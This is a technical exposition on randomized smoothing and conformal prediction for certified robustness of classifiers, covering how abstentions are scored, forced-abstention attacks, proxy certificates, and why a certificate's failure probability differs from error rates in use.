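Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error. Other measures leave abstentions out of the denominator. A third approach averages the certified radius over the whole test set, counting each abstention as zero. Sun and colleagues likewise assign a radius of zero to inputs without a certificate when they compare noise levels.

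The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose we run certification on 100 inputs with ordinary settings and get 60 correct classes, 15 wrong ones and 25 abstentions. The correct certificates have an average radius of 0.8. If we then require a more decisive vote, the procedure returns 36 correct classes and 4 wrong ones, and abstains on the other 60 inputs. The 36 correct certificates that remain are those with the largest radii, which average 1.0.

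| Measure | Ordinary settings | Cautious settings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, abstentions counted as errors | 60% | 36% |
| Accuracy, abstentions left out | 80% | 90% |
| Average radius, zero for abstentions and errors | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Average radius, abstentions left out and zero for errors | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The cautious settings lose 24 correct answers that the ordinary settings gave, and they add none. They look better only when we leave abstentions out of the score. Scored that way, a procedure that correctly answers one easy input and abstains on the other 99 would get 100%.

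The same reversal occurs in the ImageNet results above. Leaving out the abstentions gives an accuracy of 74% with 100 copies, 71% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000, so using the fewest copies appears to be best. Counting them as errors gives 65%, 68% and 69%.

Fischer and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment on three-dimensional objects, in which a model assigns each point on an object's surface to a part, such as the wing of an aeroplane. They raised the threshold τ, the top-class probability that a point needs to get a label, in steps from 0.75 to 0.99. The share of points with a correct label fell from 62% to 20%, and abstentions rose from 32% to 78%. Accuracy among the labelled points stayed between 91% and 93%, so a reader who saw only that accuracy would not know that the model labelled about a fifth of the points at the strictest setting.

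Accuracy on answered inputs is still useful to someone who has received an answer and wants to know how far to trust such answers in general, but it needs to be reported with the abstention rate. Fischer and colleagues report both for every setting, so readers can work out the other versions of accuracy.

Some abstentions do not lower the reported accuracy under any of these conventions, because they fall on pixels that belong to no class in the evaluation. In street scenes, the bonnet of the camera car is one such area. Fischer and colleagues mention these areas as one reason their certified models stay close to the base model's accuracy despite abstaining on many pixels.

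Li treats abstentions differently from one measure to another. Certified accuracy counts them as errors, but the median radius covers only the inputs that received a certificate. For LLaMA3-8B on RT-IoT2022, that median is 0.045, based on the 22% of connections without an abstention. If abstentions counted as a radius of 0, the median would be 0. Another measure, smooth accuracy, is 36% for the same model. Since the procedure returned a class for only 22% of the connections, at least 14 of the 36 percentage points must come from cases where it abstained but its leading class was right, and a user would not have received those answers.

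The abstention rate alone is also a poor measure of quality. With Qwen3-8B on RT-IoT2022, the abstention rate was 27% with noise on all features and 60% with noise on only the attacker's features. The certified accuracies at a radius of 0.05 were almost equal, at 9% and 10%, because most of the additional answers with noise on all features were wrong or had too small a radius.

When abstentions count as errors, a classifier can score lower than random guessing, which never abstains. Li measured certified accuracies of 14% and 21% for models that had not yet been trained on noise. The dataset had four equally common classes, so guessing would give 25%.

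For the same reason, certified accuracy at radius zero can be lower than g's ordinary accuracy, although Cohen and colleagues treat the two as the same. If f returns the true class on 45% of noisy copies and no other class on more than 20%, g is correct, but CERTIFY abstains. This may be why CERTIFY gave 67% on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and PREDICT gave 69%, but differences between the test images could also explain the two-point gap.

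A procedure can also avoid abstentions by replacing the votes with an approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* runs the network once, calculates roughly how noise would affect its output, and samples from the resulting distribution. Like CERTIFY, it abstains if the lower bound is at most one half. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, the paper reports a certified accuracy at radius zero of 85.4% for this method and 8.4% for standard smoothing. Standard smoothing estimates the class probabilities very precisely from 100,000 real noisy copies, so if the true class had a clear majority on 85% of the images, it would have certified those images too. The gap of 77 points suggests that most of the new certificates do not describe g. The confidence bound accounts only for the randomness of sampling from the approximation, not for the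 error in the approximation itself.

### Forced abstention

All the rates so far come from unattacked inputs. A certificate describes g, but users receive the output of PREDICT, which can abstain at a point within the radius R where g's class has not changed. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by looking for a perturbation slightly shorter than R that lowers the probability of c_A to just over one half. The perturbed input is then nearly a tie, so PREDICT often abstains.

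The earlier example, an input with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, has a radius of 0.641. For this example, the table shows how often PREDICT abstains with α = 0.001 if f is the worst-case classifier from the theorem's proof, which has a flat boundary.

| Length of perturbation | Remaining probability of c_A | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | practically never | practically never | practically never |
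| 0.5 | 0.61 | 87% | under 0.1% | practically never |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | over 99% | 90% | under 0.1% |
| 0.63 | 0.51 | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |

More copies narrow the vulnerable zone but do not remove it. With 100 copies, PREDICT abstains on more than half of its runs in roughly the outer third of the radius. With 10,000 copies, it does so only in the outer 3%.

In reply, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the probability of c_A exceeds that of every other class by some margin m. They do not work it out, but their proof supplies what is needed. After a perturbation of length d, the probability of c_A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and all other classes together have at most the remainder. The margin is therefore at least m as long as the probability of c_A is at least (1 + m)/2, which holds for every d up to

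R_m = σ[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2)].

With m = 0, this is the usual radius. With m = 0.2, c_A keeps a probability of at least 0.6, so PREDICT with 1,000 copies abstains on only about 0.1% of runs, but the radius in the example falls from 0.641 to 0.514. For a similar abstention rate, 10,000 copies require a much smaller margin and give a radius of about 0.60, while 100 copies give only about 0.22. In practice the lower bound L replaces p_A, so the claim about the margin can be false with probability up to α.

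The same problem affects SegCertify. Fischer and colleagues state that their ideal model's labels do not change within the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). When τ is above one half, their proof shows only that the most probable class stays the same. The probability of that class can still fall below τ, in which case the model abstains. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, a pixel with a top-class probability of 0.8 could lose its label after a perturbation of 0.042, a quarter of the certified radius. An attacker within the radius therefore can't change a certified "pedestrian" label to "road", but may be able to make the model abstain on that pixel.

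Abstentions can also reveal information. Jin and colleagues use smoothing to protect privacy, on the grounds that someone who sees only the class can't distinguish an input from others within its radius. Their theorem limits such an observer's advantage over guessing to α/2. This reasoning applies to g's class, but an observer who also sees abstentions can easily distinguish an input that never causes one from a neighbour that causes one on 90% of runs.

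### The cost of handing over

When a procedure abstains, something else has to decide, usually a person or a simpler system. Whether this is better than using g's answer depends on the drawbacks of handing over the decision and on how often g would have been wrong.

Let h be the loss from handing over one image and e the loss from one wrong answer, and assume that the person who takes over is always right. In the ImageNet results, the average loss per image is roughly 0.12h + 0.23e with 100 copies and 0.01h + 0.30e with 10,000. The smaller sample is therefore better if h is less than about 64% of e. If the person is wrong on a fifth of the images, the limit falls to about 44%. For an image-sorting service, a manual check might be worse than a mistake, which would favor the larger sample. In medical screening, a missed disease is far worse than a second look, so the smaller sample's additional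 abstentions would be worth having.

People also have limited time to review abstentions. If an analyst had to review every abstention among 10,000 network connections, the abstention rates Li measured for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 would mean 800 reviews with noise on the attacker's features and 6,800 with noise on all features. These numbers are illustrative, because Li tested equal numbers of connections from each class, whereas most real traffic is normal. A vehicle that has to brake within a second can't wait for a person, so it needs an automatic response to abstentions.

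An attacker who can force abstentions can choose when the fallback takes over. If an intrusion detector lets unclassified traffic through, forcing an abstention works as well as evading detection. If it blocks such traffic, an attacker who can alter other people's connections can get those connections blocked. Sending every abstention to an analyst lets the attacker overload the analyst. Using an ordinary undefended classifier as the fallback is worse still, since the same small perturbation can force an abstention and then fool that classifier.

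## Guarantees that hold over the distribution of inputs

The failure probability α is taken over repeated noise draws at one input. A claim about how often failures occur across inputs requires a named source of inputs, such as the images from one hospital's scanners, and a sample that represents this source. It also requires an exact definition of failure, because "g misclassifies an unaltered input" and "an attacker can change g's answer with a perturbation shorter than r" are different events with different frequencies.

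The simplest way to get a representative sample is to draw inputs independently from the source. Some methods need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the sampled inputs and the later ones is equally probable. Independent draws from an unchanging source satisfy this condition, but it fails if the source changes after sampling or if an attacker picks the inputs.

The 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet images is uncertain because of both the noise and the choice of images. False certificates account for about 1 percentage point of uncertainty, by their Theorem 6. If the 500 images are a random sample, the 95% margin for the choice of images is 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or about 4.4 points. Reducing this margin requires more images, not more noisy copies of each one. With 10,000 images, it would fall to about 1 point, and the uncertainty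 from false certificates would fall to about 0.2 points.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability. The user picks a permitted error κ, often 10%, and collects n labelled inputs that played no part in training, the calibration set. The method also needs a score s(x, y) that is high when class y fits input x, such as the probability that a network assigns to y. It then takes three steps:

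1. Compute the score of the true class for every calibration input.
2. Sort these n scores and take the k-th lowest as the threshold q, where k is κ(n + 1) rounded down.
3. For a new input, return every class whose score is at least q.

With 99 calibration inputs and κ = 10%, q is the tenth-lowest score. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its true-class score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls below q with probability 10/100. In general,

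P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − κ,

where C(X) is the returned set and Y is the true class. The argument works for any classifier and any score. A poor classifier still reaches the promised coverage, but it needs larger sets to do so.

This guarantee is marginal, because the probability is an average over both the calibration set and the new input. Once the calibration set is fixed, coverage may be higher or lower than 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration inputs. Coverage also differs between kinds of input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski point out in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) that if the score is the network's probability, the sets tend to cover easy inputs more than 90% of the time and hard ones less.

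Unlike a certificate, a prediction set makes a claim about the true class, which is why calibration needs labels.

### Prediction sets under attack

An attacker who alters the new input breaks exchangeability, and coverage can then fall far below 1 − κ. Robust conformal prediction aims to keep the true class in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − κ under every perturbation of length at most r. The calibration inputs remain unaltered.

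In 2021, Gendler and colleagues proposed using smoothing for this. They replaced each score with its average over Gaussian noise, s̄(x, y) = E_ε[s(x + ε, y)]. If the original scores lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length r can lower an average score of v only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − r/σ),

the same expression that limits how far the top-class probability can fall. Lowering the threshold from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) therefore preserves the coverage.

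Coverage is a probability over inputs, but the average score is an expected value over noise, which has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that the 2021 method's guarantee did not hold in practice, because its proof applied to exact averages while its implementation used sample averages without bounding their error.

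Putting a separate confidence bound on every average is not enough, because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set, so all of the bounds have to hold at once. Yan and colleagues note that with 10,000 calibration inputs and 99.9% confidence for each, the chance that every bound holds is only about 0.005%.

Their solution is to treat the sample average itself as the score. Call it ŝ(x, y), computed from N noisy copies. Since each input gets fresh noise in the same way, the sample averages are exchangeable whenever the inputs are, and the calibration inputs need no error bound. The new input still needs two, because the smoothing formula links the exact averages before and after the attack. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample average of values between 0 and 1 misses the exact average in a given direction by more than

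b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

with probability at most β. The corrected method accepts class y for the received input x̃ if

ŝ(x̃, y) + b ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q − b) − r/σ).

The b on the left allows for error at the received input, and the b on the right allows for error at the clean input, which the system never receives. Each allowance can fail with probability β, so the method calibrates q with a permitted error of κ − 2β to keep the total error at most κ.

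Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and β = 0.001, which makes b about 0.116. They aimed for 90% coverage against perturbations of length σ/2. With the original scores, the corrected method returned every class for every image, including all 1,000 classes on ImageNet. This can happen because, for r = σ/2, even a class with an average score of zero passes if q is below about 0.36. When the scores are the network's probabilities, q is that low as soon as a tenth of the images have a true-class score below 0.36. The coverage guarantee still holds, since the set of all classes always contains the true one, but that set is useless because it doesn't rule out any class.

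To get smaller sets, they rescaled the scores before averaging, so that lowering the threshold lets in fewer extra classes. The average set then had 2.3 classes on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it had 59, after they also replaced Hoeffding's bound with one that uses the observed variance. Increasing the number of noisy copies from 256 to 4,096 reduced the CIFAR-10 average from 2.3 classes to 1.8.

### Fewer noise samples per prediction set

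*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number of noisy copies by converting scores into yes-or-no votes. A class gets one vote for each copy on which its score reaches a cutoff. The method sets this cutoff so that, for a share 1 − κ of the calibration inputs, the true class gets votes from at least 60% of the copies. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower a 60% share to no less than about 40%. The robust set therefore contains every class that gets votes from at least that share of the copies. This conversion from 60% to 40% is the only certificate the method needs, whereas earlier methods needed one for each calibration or test input.

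Votes also allow the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is usually tighter than Hoeffding's. The method computes one bound for each of the n calibration inputs and one for each of the K classes at the test input. Each bound may fail with probability at most η/(n + K), so the chance that any of them fails is at most η. The method calibrates with a permitted error of κ − η, so the total error is at most κ, again by the union bound. Dividing η by n + K is stricter than necessary, because coverage depends only on whether the set contains the true class. At the test input, only the true class's bound has to hold, so n + 1 bounds would be enough. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and at most 250 calibration images, this would be at most about a fifth as many bounds.

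On CIFAR-10, 150 copies per image were enough to produce small sets. The best earlier method, from the 2024 paper by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, needed about 2,000. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and a coverage target of 90%, that earlier method still returned every class.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) then removed the estimate. Its method adds noise once to each calibration input and once to the test input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy copies with a stricter coverage target. The method doesn't average over noise, so it has no sampling error to correct. Because the noise is part of the data, one probability covers the inputs and the noise together.

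With the calibration set fixed, the prediction set for a clean input contains the true class with some probability v over that input's noise. An attack can lower v to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − r/σ). The value of v is unknown and differs between inputs, but this bound is convex in v, so by Jensen's inequality its average over inputs is at least its value at the average v. It is therefore enough to choose a coverage target for clean inputs at which the bound equals 1 − κ. For 90% coverage under attack with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, that target is about 96.3%.

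On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the prediction sets contained an average of 3.7 classes at r = 0.25, 5.3 at r = 0.5, and all ten at r = 0.75. The largest radius requires about 99.7% coverage on clean inputs, but the experiment used only about 205 calibration images. Even a threshold at the lowest of 205 scores guarantees only 99.5% coverage, so the method had to include every class. A larger calibration set would have avoided this.

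The sets were about as large as those the voting method produced with 64 to 128 copies. On 5,000 ImageNet images, with a large network that removes the noise before classifying, processing one copy of each image took 2 minutes and 46 seconds, and processing 128 copies of each took 5 hours and 55 minutes.

The drawback is that the set for a given image varies more from run to run than with the voting method. Under attack, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over fresh noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

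### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies the same ideas to certificates. Its cheap substitute for smoothing, called a proxy, either approves an answer or rejects it, and can be wrong about an individual input. Its guarantee limits the marginal false-approval rate,

P[g(X̃) ≠ g(X) and the proxy approves X̃] ≤ κ,

where X is a clean input from the source and X̃ is the version that the system receives. The attacker may choose any X̃ within distance r of X, knowing the network and the clean input but not the noise that the proxy will draw. The probability is over the calibration set, the clean input and this noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* sets κ = 5% in most experiments.

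The proxy adds noise to the received input once, runs the network, and approves the answer if its score on this noisy copy exceeds a threshold λ. Calibration determines λ from n clean inputs, typically 200 to 500. They need no labels, because the failure event is a change of answer and doesn't involve the true class. The steps are:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate at radius r on every calibration input.
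2. Add noise once to each input and record the score that its predicted class gets.
3. For a candidate λ, count the inputs that smoothing did not certify but the proxy would approve. Call this count A(λ).
4. Choose the smallest λ for which (1 + A(λ))/(n + 1) is at most κ_r, where κ_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) − r/σ).

Step 4 uses κ_r instead of κ because an attack can raise the chance of approval. With κ = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, κ_r is about 2.7%.

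The proof begins with the certificate at the clean input. If that certificate holds, no perturbation up to length r changes g's answer. A false approval is therefore possible only if smoothing does not certify the clean input and the proxy approves the received one. The attacker can't influence the first condition, because the clean input came before the attack. The system never has to check this condition, because it matters only in the proof and on the calibration inputs, which are clean.

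The attacker can influence the second condition only to a limited extent. The proxy gives a yes-or-no answer on a noisy copy, so the smoothing formula applies to it too. If the proxy approves noisy copies of the clean input with probability v, it approves noisy copies of the received input with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + r/σ). This bound is concave in v, so Jensen's inequality applies again, here giving an upper limit. If v averages at most 2.7% over clean inputs, the average approval probability under attack is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.027) + 0.28), which is 5%.

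It remains to show that the clean average is at most κ_r. Suppose the threshold were computed from all n + 1 inputs, including the new one, so that at most a share κ_r of them were approved without a certificate. Each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one, so the new input would be approved without a certificate with probability at most κ_r. The actual threshold is computed without the new input and counts it as a failure in advance, which is the 1 in the numerator. This makes the actual threshold at least as strict, so the same bound holds. This argument is called conformal risk control, and it extends conformal prediction from missed classes to other kinds of loss.

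The 5% limit leaves out two small errors. The calibration certificates come from noise samples and can be false, which raises the limit to 5.1%. The proof assumes the returned answer is g's exact class, but the experiments use a majority vote among 50 noisy copies. Near a tie, this vote can differ from g even where the certificate is true.

### The ImageNet results

The main ImageNet experiment used a standard network, ResNet-50, with σ = 0.5, r = 0.14 and κ = 5%.

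| Method | Images certified or approved | Also correctly classified | Runs for the certificate | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | not reported | 779 | 829 |

The proxy alone needs one run for its decision and 50 for the vote that determines the answer, so the total number of runs falls by a factor of 39. The paper's headline speed-up of 1,950 leaves out the vote. The reduction in the last row is smaller because every rejected image still goes through smoothing. It may also be slightly overstated, because the 779 runs correspond to rejecting 39.9% of the images, while an approval rate of 56.11% implies rejecting 43.9%, which would take about 857 runs.

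*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports an error of 2.29% for the proxy and describes such errors as well below the 5% limit. The 2.29% appears to be the share of clean test images that the proxy approved but smoothing did not certify. It is almost certainly not a rate of changed answers. The last row supports this reading, because 70.06% plus 2.29% is exactly 72.35%, and the results at other radii support it too.

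| Radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Reported error | κ_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% | 5.00% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% | 2.71% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% | 1.60% |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% | 0.41% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | none | 0.08% |

At radius zero the attacker can't change anything, yet the reported error is 4.17%. The errors also follow κ_r closely, as they should if they measure what calibration controls. So 2.29% should be compared with 2.7%, which leaves a much narrower margin than 5%. The rate of changed answers under a real attack is probably lower than either number. Many images that smoothing fails to certify have no adversarial example within the radius, and an attacker who wants a false approval has to find an adversarial example that the proxy also approves.

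The paper also reports a direct attack on CIFAR-10 images, which gave an error of 0.69% at r = 0.12. The same experiment gave an error of 1.91% at radius zero, where the attack cannot alter the image, so this measure too must include more than changed answers.

At r = 0.75 the proxy approves no images. The 1 in the numerator of step 4 contributes 1/(n + 1), which must fit within the permitted rate, and keeping it below 0.08% requires about 1,200 calibration images. The more compute-intensive version of the tuning avoids this problem by bounding the worst case separately for each calibration input. With a larger network and 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, it approved 38.9% of images at that radius.

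### What the false-approval rate leaves open

The false-approval rate is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones, and its limit does not apply separately to any class or group. In the paper's CIFAR-10 results at r = 0.12, averaged over 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each, the proxy approved 47.0% of test images. Images approved without a smoothing certificate made up 2.80% of all test images, just within the limit κ_r of 2.97%, but 6.0% of approved images.

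Among approved images of cats and deer, 12% lacked a certificate, because the proxy approved only about a quarter of the images in those classes. For ships, the share was 3.8%. The proxy approved 3.46% of all truck images despite their lacking a certificate, which is above the limit for the average. The share varied even more with the score than with the class. About 10% of the images that scored just above the threshold lacked a certificate, compared with 0.1% of the highest-scoring tenth of images. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would fix the differences between classes but would require a calibration set for each one.

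The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, but a user normally has only one. In the same experiment, the rate had a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points across calibration sets, so it exceeded 2.97% for many of them. With 5,000 calibration images, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 percentage points.

One could instead control the share of changed answers that the proxy approves. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* rejects this option because the denominator, the number of changed answers, would depend on how robust the classifier is. For a very robust classifier, few answers would change, so a handful of calibration images would determine the estimate.

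### Pointwise and marginal guarantees compared

A pointwise guarantee holds at each fixed input, so it also holds on average over any source of inputs. Suppose a system runs CERTIFY on the received input and approves the answer only if the radius exceeds r. If the certificate is true, g gives the same answer at the clean input, which lies within that radius of the received input. The system therefore approves a changed answer with probability at most α = 0.001 for every clean input, regardless of its source. With the proxy, this probability can be as high as 5%, fifty times as much, and that bound holds only for inputs from the calibrated source. However, the proxy needs 51 runs instead of 2,000.

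The difference matters when the source of inputs changes. If someone calibrates a proxy on daytime photographs and the camera then runs at night, the false-approval rate may rise above 5% unnoticed. Smoothing will probably certify fewer night photographs, but the limit α still applies to each of them. The paper suggests recalibrating the proxy on a few recent inputs, which is practical because they need no labels. But they have to be clean, and it may be hard to tell which ones are when the system is under attack.

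An attacker can choose both which input to alter and how to alter it. The proxy's guarantee covers every choice of perturbation but assumes that the clean inputs are drawn at random from the source. Suppose that only 5% of the images in the source can be altered so that the proxy approves a changed answer, and that for those images it always does. The false-approval rate is then 5%, as guaranteed, but an attacker who submits only those images succeeds every time. Against CERTIFY, each such attempt would succeed with probability at most 0.001.

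With κ = 10%, the conformal prediction set contains the true class for at least 90% of inputs from the source, averaged over calibration sets. By contrast, α does not specify how often answers are correct.

The two kinds of guarantee also make accuracies harder to compare. At r = 0.14, the proxy approved correct answers on 48.53% of ImageNet images. The best competing method in the paper, LipNeXt, is a network whose design limits how fast its output can change. It certified 41.2%, also with a single run for the certificate. LipNeXt's certificates are pointwise and involve no sampling, so the two percentages measure different things. Removing every approval that lacked a smoothing certificate would leave the proxy with at least 46.2%, still more than LipNeXt, but users cannot tell which approvals those are.

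A system that uses a proxy and falls back on smoothing should record which method approved each answer, because only the approvals from smoothing are pointwise.

### Robustness to random perturbations

Probabilistic robustness uses yet another probability. It is the share of random perturbations that leave a classifier's answer at one input unchanged,

P_δ[f(x + δ) = f(x)],

where δ follows a chosen distribution, for example a uniform one over all perturbations of length 1. The input and the classifier are fixed. This is a reasonable measure when perturbations arise by accident, as with sensor noise, but it says little about attacks.

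Suppose a flat boundary between two classes lies 0.05 from an ImageNet picture. An attacker can cross it with a perturbation slightly longer than 0.05. A random perturbation of length 1 spreads over 150,528 dimensions and typically moves the picture only about 0.0026 towards or away from the boundary. Its chance of crossing the boundary is below 10⁻⁸⁰. A test with 100,000 random perturbations would find no change of class, even though an adversarial example lies very close to the picture.

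Smoothing also starts from a probability over random perturbations, p_A, but its guarantee applies to g, not f. In the example above, f has an adversarial example at a distance of just over 0.05, no matter how high its probabilistic robustness is.

The counterpart of this measure in conformal prediction is "probabilistically robust coverage", which Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2023. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski contrast it with their own worst-case coverage. Probabilistically robust coverage requires the set to contain the true class only on average over the perturbations around an input. An attacker who can find the perturbations that remove the true class from the set could do so on far more than 10% of inputs without violating this guarantee.

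## Why a certificate's failure probability is not a failure rate in use

A deployed system that answers with PREDICT can be wrong because g misclassifies the input, or because PREDICT returns a different class from g. The failure probability α limits only how often the second happens. In the experiments so far, nearly all wrong answers came from g's own errors, and the number of those depends on the inputs.

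### A bound for a running system

Let X be a clean input from some source and Y its true class. An attacker who may know the whole classifier adds a perturbation shorter than r. The system then draws fresh noise, runs PREDICT on the altered input, and either returns a class or abstains.

Suppose g is correct at X and robust at radius r. Then g still returns Y at the altered input, so a wrong answer requires PREDICT to return a class other than g's, which happens with probability at most α. For every other X, assume the worst, which is that the system always answers wrongly. Adding the two cases gives

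P(wrong answer) ≤ P(g is not both correct and robust at r) + α.

The first term on the right depends only on g and the source of inputs, so drawing more noise samples does not reduce it. Abstentions don't count as wrong answers here, so the bound does not limit them.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, so the estimated bound is 51% + 0.1% = 51.1%. If those images are a random sample of the source, allowing for sampling error and false certificates raises the bound to about 56%, at 95% confidence. Lowering α to one in a million would reduce the estimated bound to 51.0%.

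The table gives the estimated bound for two of their classifiers, both with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Perturbations shorter than | ImageNet, certified accuracy | ImageNet, bound | CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 57% | 43.1% | 66% | 34.1% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54.1% | 43% | 57.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 63.1% | 22% | 78.1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 71.1% | 8% | 92.1% |

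α contributes 0.1 points to every bound in the table. It would matter as much as the first term only if g were correct and robust on 99.9% of inputs.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every image without a certificate as a success for the attacker. But the error rate under the best attack can't be lower than the error rate without an attack, since an attacker can always leave the image alone. For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 10,000 noisy copies was wrong on 30% of unaltered images, so the error rate under the best attack shorter than 0.5 is between roughly 30% and 51%.

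A classifier can give wrong answers even when its certificates have no sampling error. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes a defense against attackers who change labels in the training data. It adds the smoothing noise to the training labels and uses a classifier simple enough that a formula can bound the class probability without sampling, so the certificate's failure probability, α, is zero. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, its certified accuracy was 75% against an attacker who could change 4% of the training labels. An undefended network did worse than random guessing at that level of attack, but up to a quarter of the defended classifier's answers could still have been wrong.

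### A million requests without an attack

Suppose a service receives a million photographs that resemble the ImageNet test images, and nobody attacks it. It runs PREDICT once on each, with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 1,000 noisy copies. At the rates Cohen and colleagues measured, it would give about 680,000 correct answers and 280,000 wrong ones, and abstain 40,000 times. On average, at most 1,000 answers would differ from those of the smoothed classifier g.

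The 280,000 answers are wrong because g misclassifies those inputs. Someone who read α as one failure per thousand uses would have predicted 1,000 wrong answers, too few by a factor of 280. The measured rates are rounded to whole percentages, so each count based on them could be off by up to 5,000.

The 1,000 is probably far higher than the actual number of disagreements with g, because the chance of a disagreement comes close to α only when two classes are nearly tied. But the limit of 1,000 holds for any million inputs, including attacked inputs and those from an unfamiliar source, while the estimate of 280,000 applies only to photographs like those in the benchmark.

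If the service lowered α to one in a million, the limit on expected disagreements would fall from 1,000 to 1, but the number of wrong answers would stay close to 280,000. If it used 10,000 copies per photograph, wrong answers would rise to about 300,000, because PREDICT would answer 30,000 more requests and g is wrong on most of those. A better base classifier would help much more. If it made g correct on one more photograph in a hundred, it would remove 10,000 errors, ten times the original limit on expected disagreements.

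### Inputs from a different source

When the source of inputs changes, the first term of the bound changes even though α stays the same. Suppose certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 49% on daytime photographs and 20% on night photographs. If 30% of requests are night photographs, certified accuracy falls to about 40% and the bound on wrong answers rises from 51% to about 60%.

Benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance in use. Cullen and colleagues point out that the standard image collections lack diversity and have geographic and cultural biases from the way they were assembled. They also warn that the ranking of certification methods can change on other kinds of data.

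In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) argue that developers of safety-critical systems such as automated cars must certify inputs sampled from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Developers must then compare the certified radii with acceptance criteria set in advance, and repeat the process after every update of the network. Certifying m inputs with n noisy copies each takes mn runs of the network, so they recommend using fewer copies. They find that cutting n by a factor of ten or a hundred commonly reduces the radius by about 20%.

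To estimate a rate in use, it is often better to test more images with fewer noisy copies of each. Fifty million runs are enough for 500 images with 100,000 copies each, or for 50,000 images with 1,000 copies each. Using 50,000 images reduces the 95% margin of error from the choice of images from about 4.4 percentage points to 0.44. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius of an image on which 90% of copies agree drops from 0.63 to 0.56. However, 1,000 unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most 2.46σ, compared with 3.81σ for 100,000, so this plan only works for fairly small radii.

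### Larger perturbations and other kinds of change

The bound assumes that every perturbation is shorter than r. Without that assumption it needs another term:

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(the perturbation is not shorter than r) + P(g is not both correct and robust at r) + α.

The new term can't be estimated from a test set, because it depends on what attackers do. An attacker who knows r has an incentive to use a perturbation larger than r. Cullen and colleagues add that access to the certificates helps attackers, who can skip the region where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

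The first term of the original bound is also an average over inputs from the source, so an attacker who submits only photographs on which g is not robust could succeed nearly every time.

A small change to an image can also have a large Euclidean length. A change of 1 step out of 255 to every value in an ImageNet picture is invisible to a person, but its length is about 1.52, three times the radius of 0.5. A uniform change would have to be smaller than a third of a step to fit within that radius. Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that a certificate for one measure of size can leave much smaller perturbations uncovered when the attacker uses another measure.

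Rotations show this even more clearly. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) turned images of handwritten digits into sets of 1,024 points, added perturbations of length 0.1 and then rotated the result. With σ = 0.1, the ordinary smoothing certificate covered almost none of the digits after a rotation of 2 degrees, because that rotation moves an average digit by about 0.37 and the certified radius could be at most 0.32 with the 10,000 noisy copies they used.

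The classifiers in this experiment are invariant to rotation by design, so rotating a digit could not change the prediction. Certificates that took this design into account lost almost nothing as the angle increased. For an ordinary network, a rotation not covered by the certificate might well change the prediction, and one would have to measure how often it does.

### Repeated queries

The limit α applies to each run of PREDICT. If each run on an input has a probability of exactly 0.001 of returning a class other than g's, the chance of at least one such answer in 1,000 independent runs is about 63%. The formula is the same as for 1,000 separate inputs.

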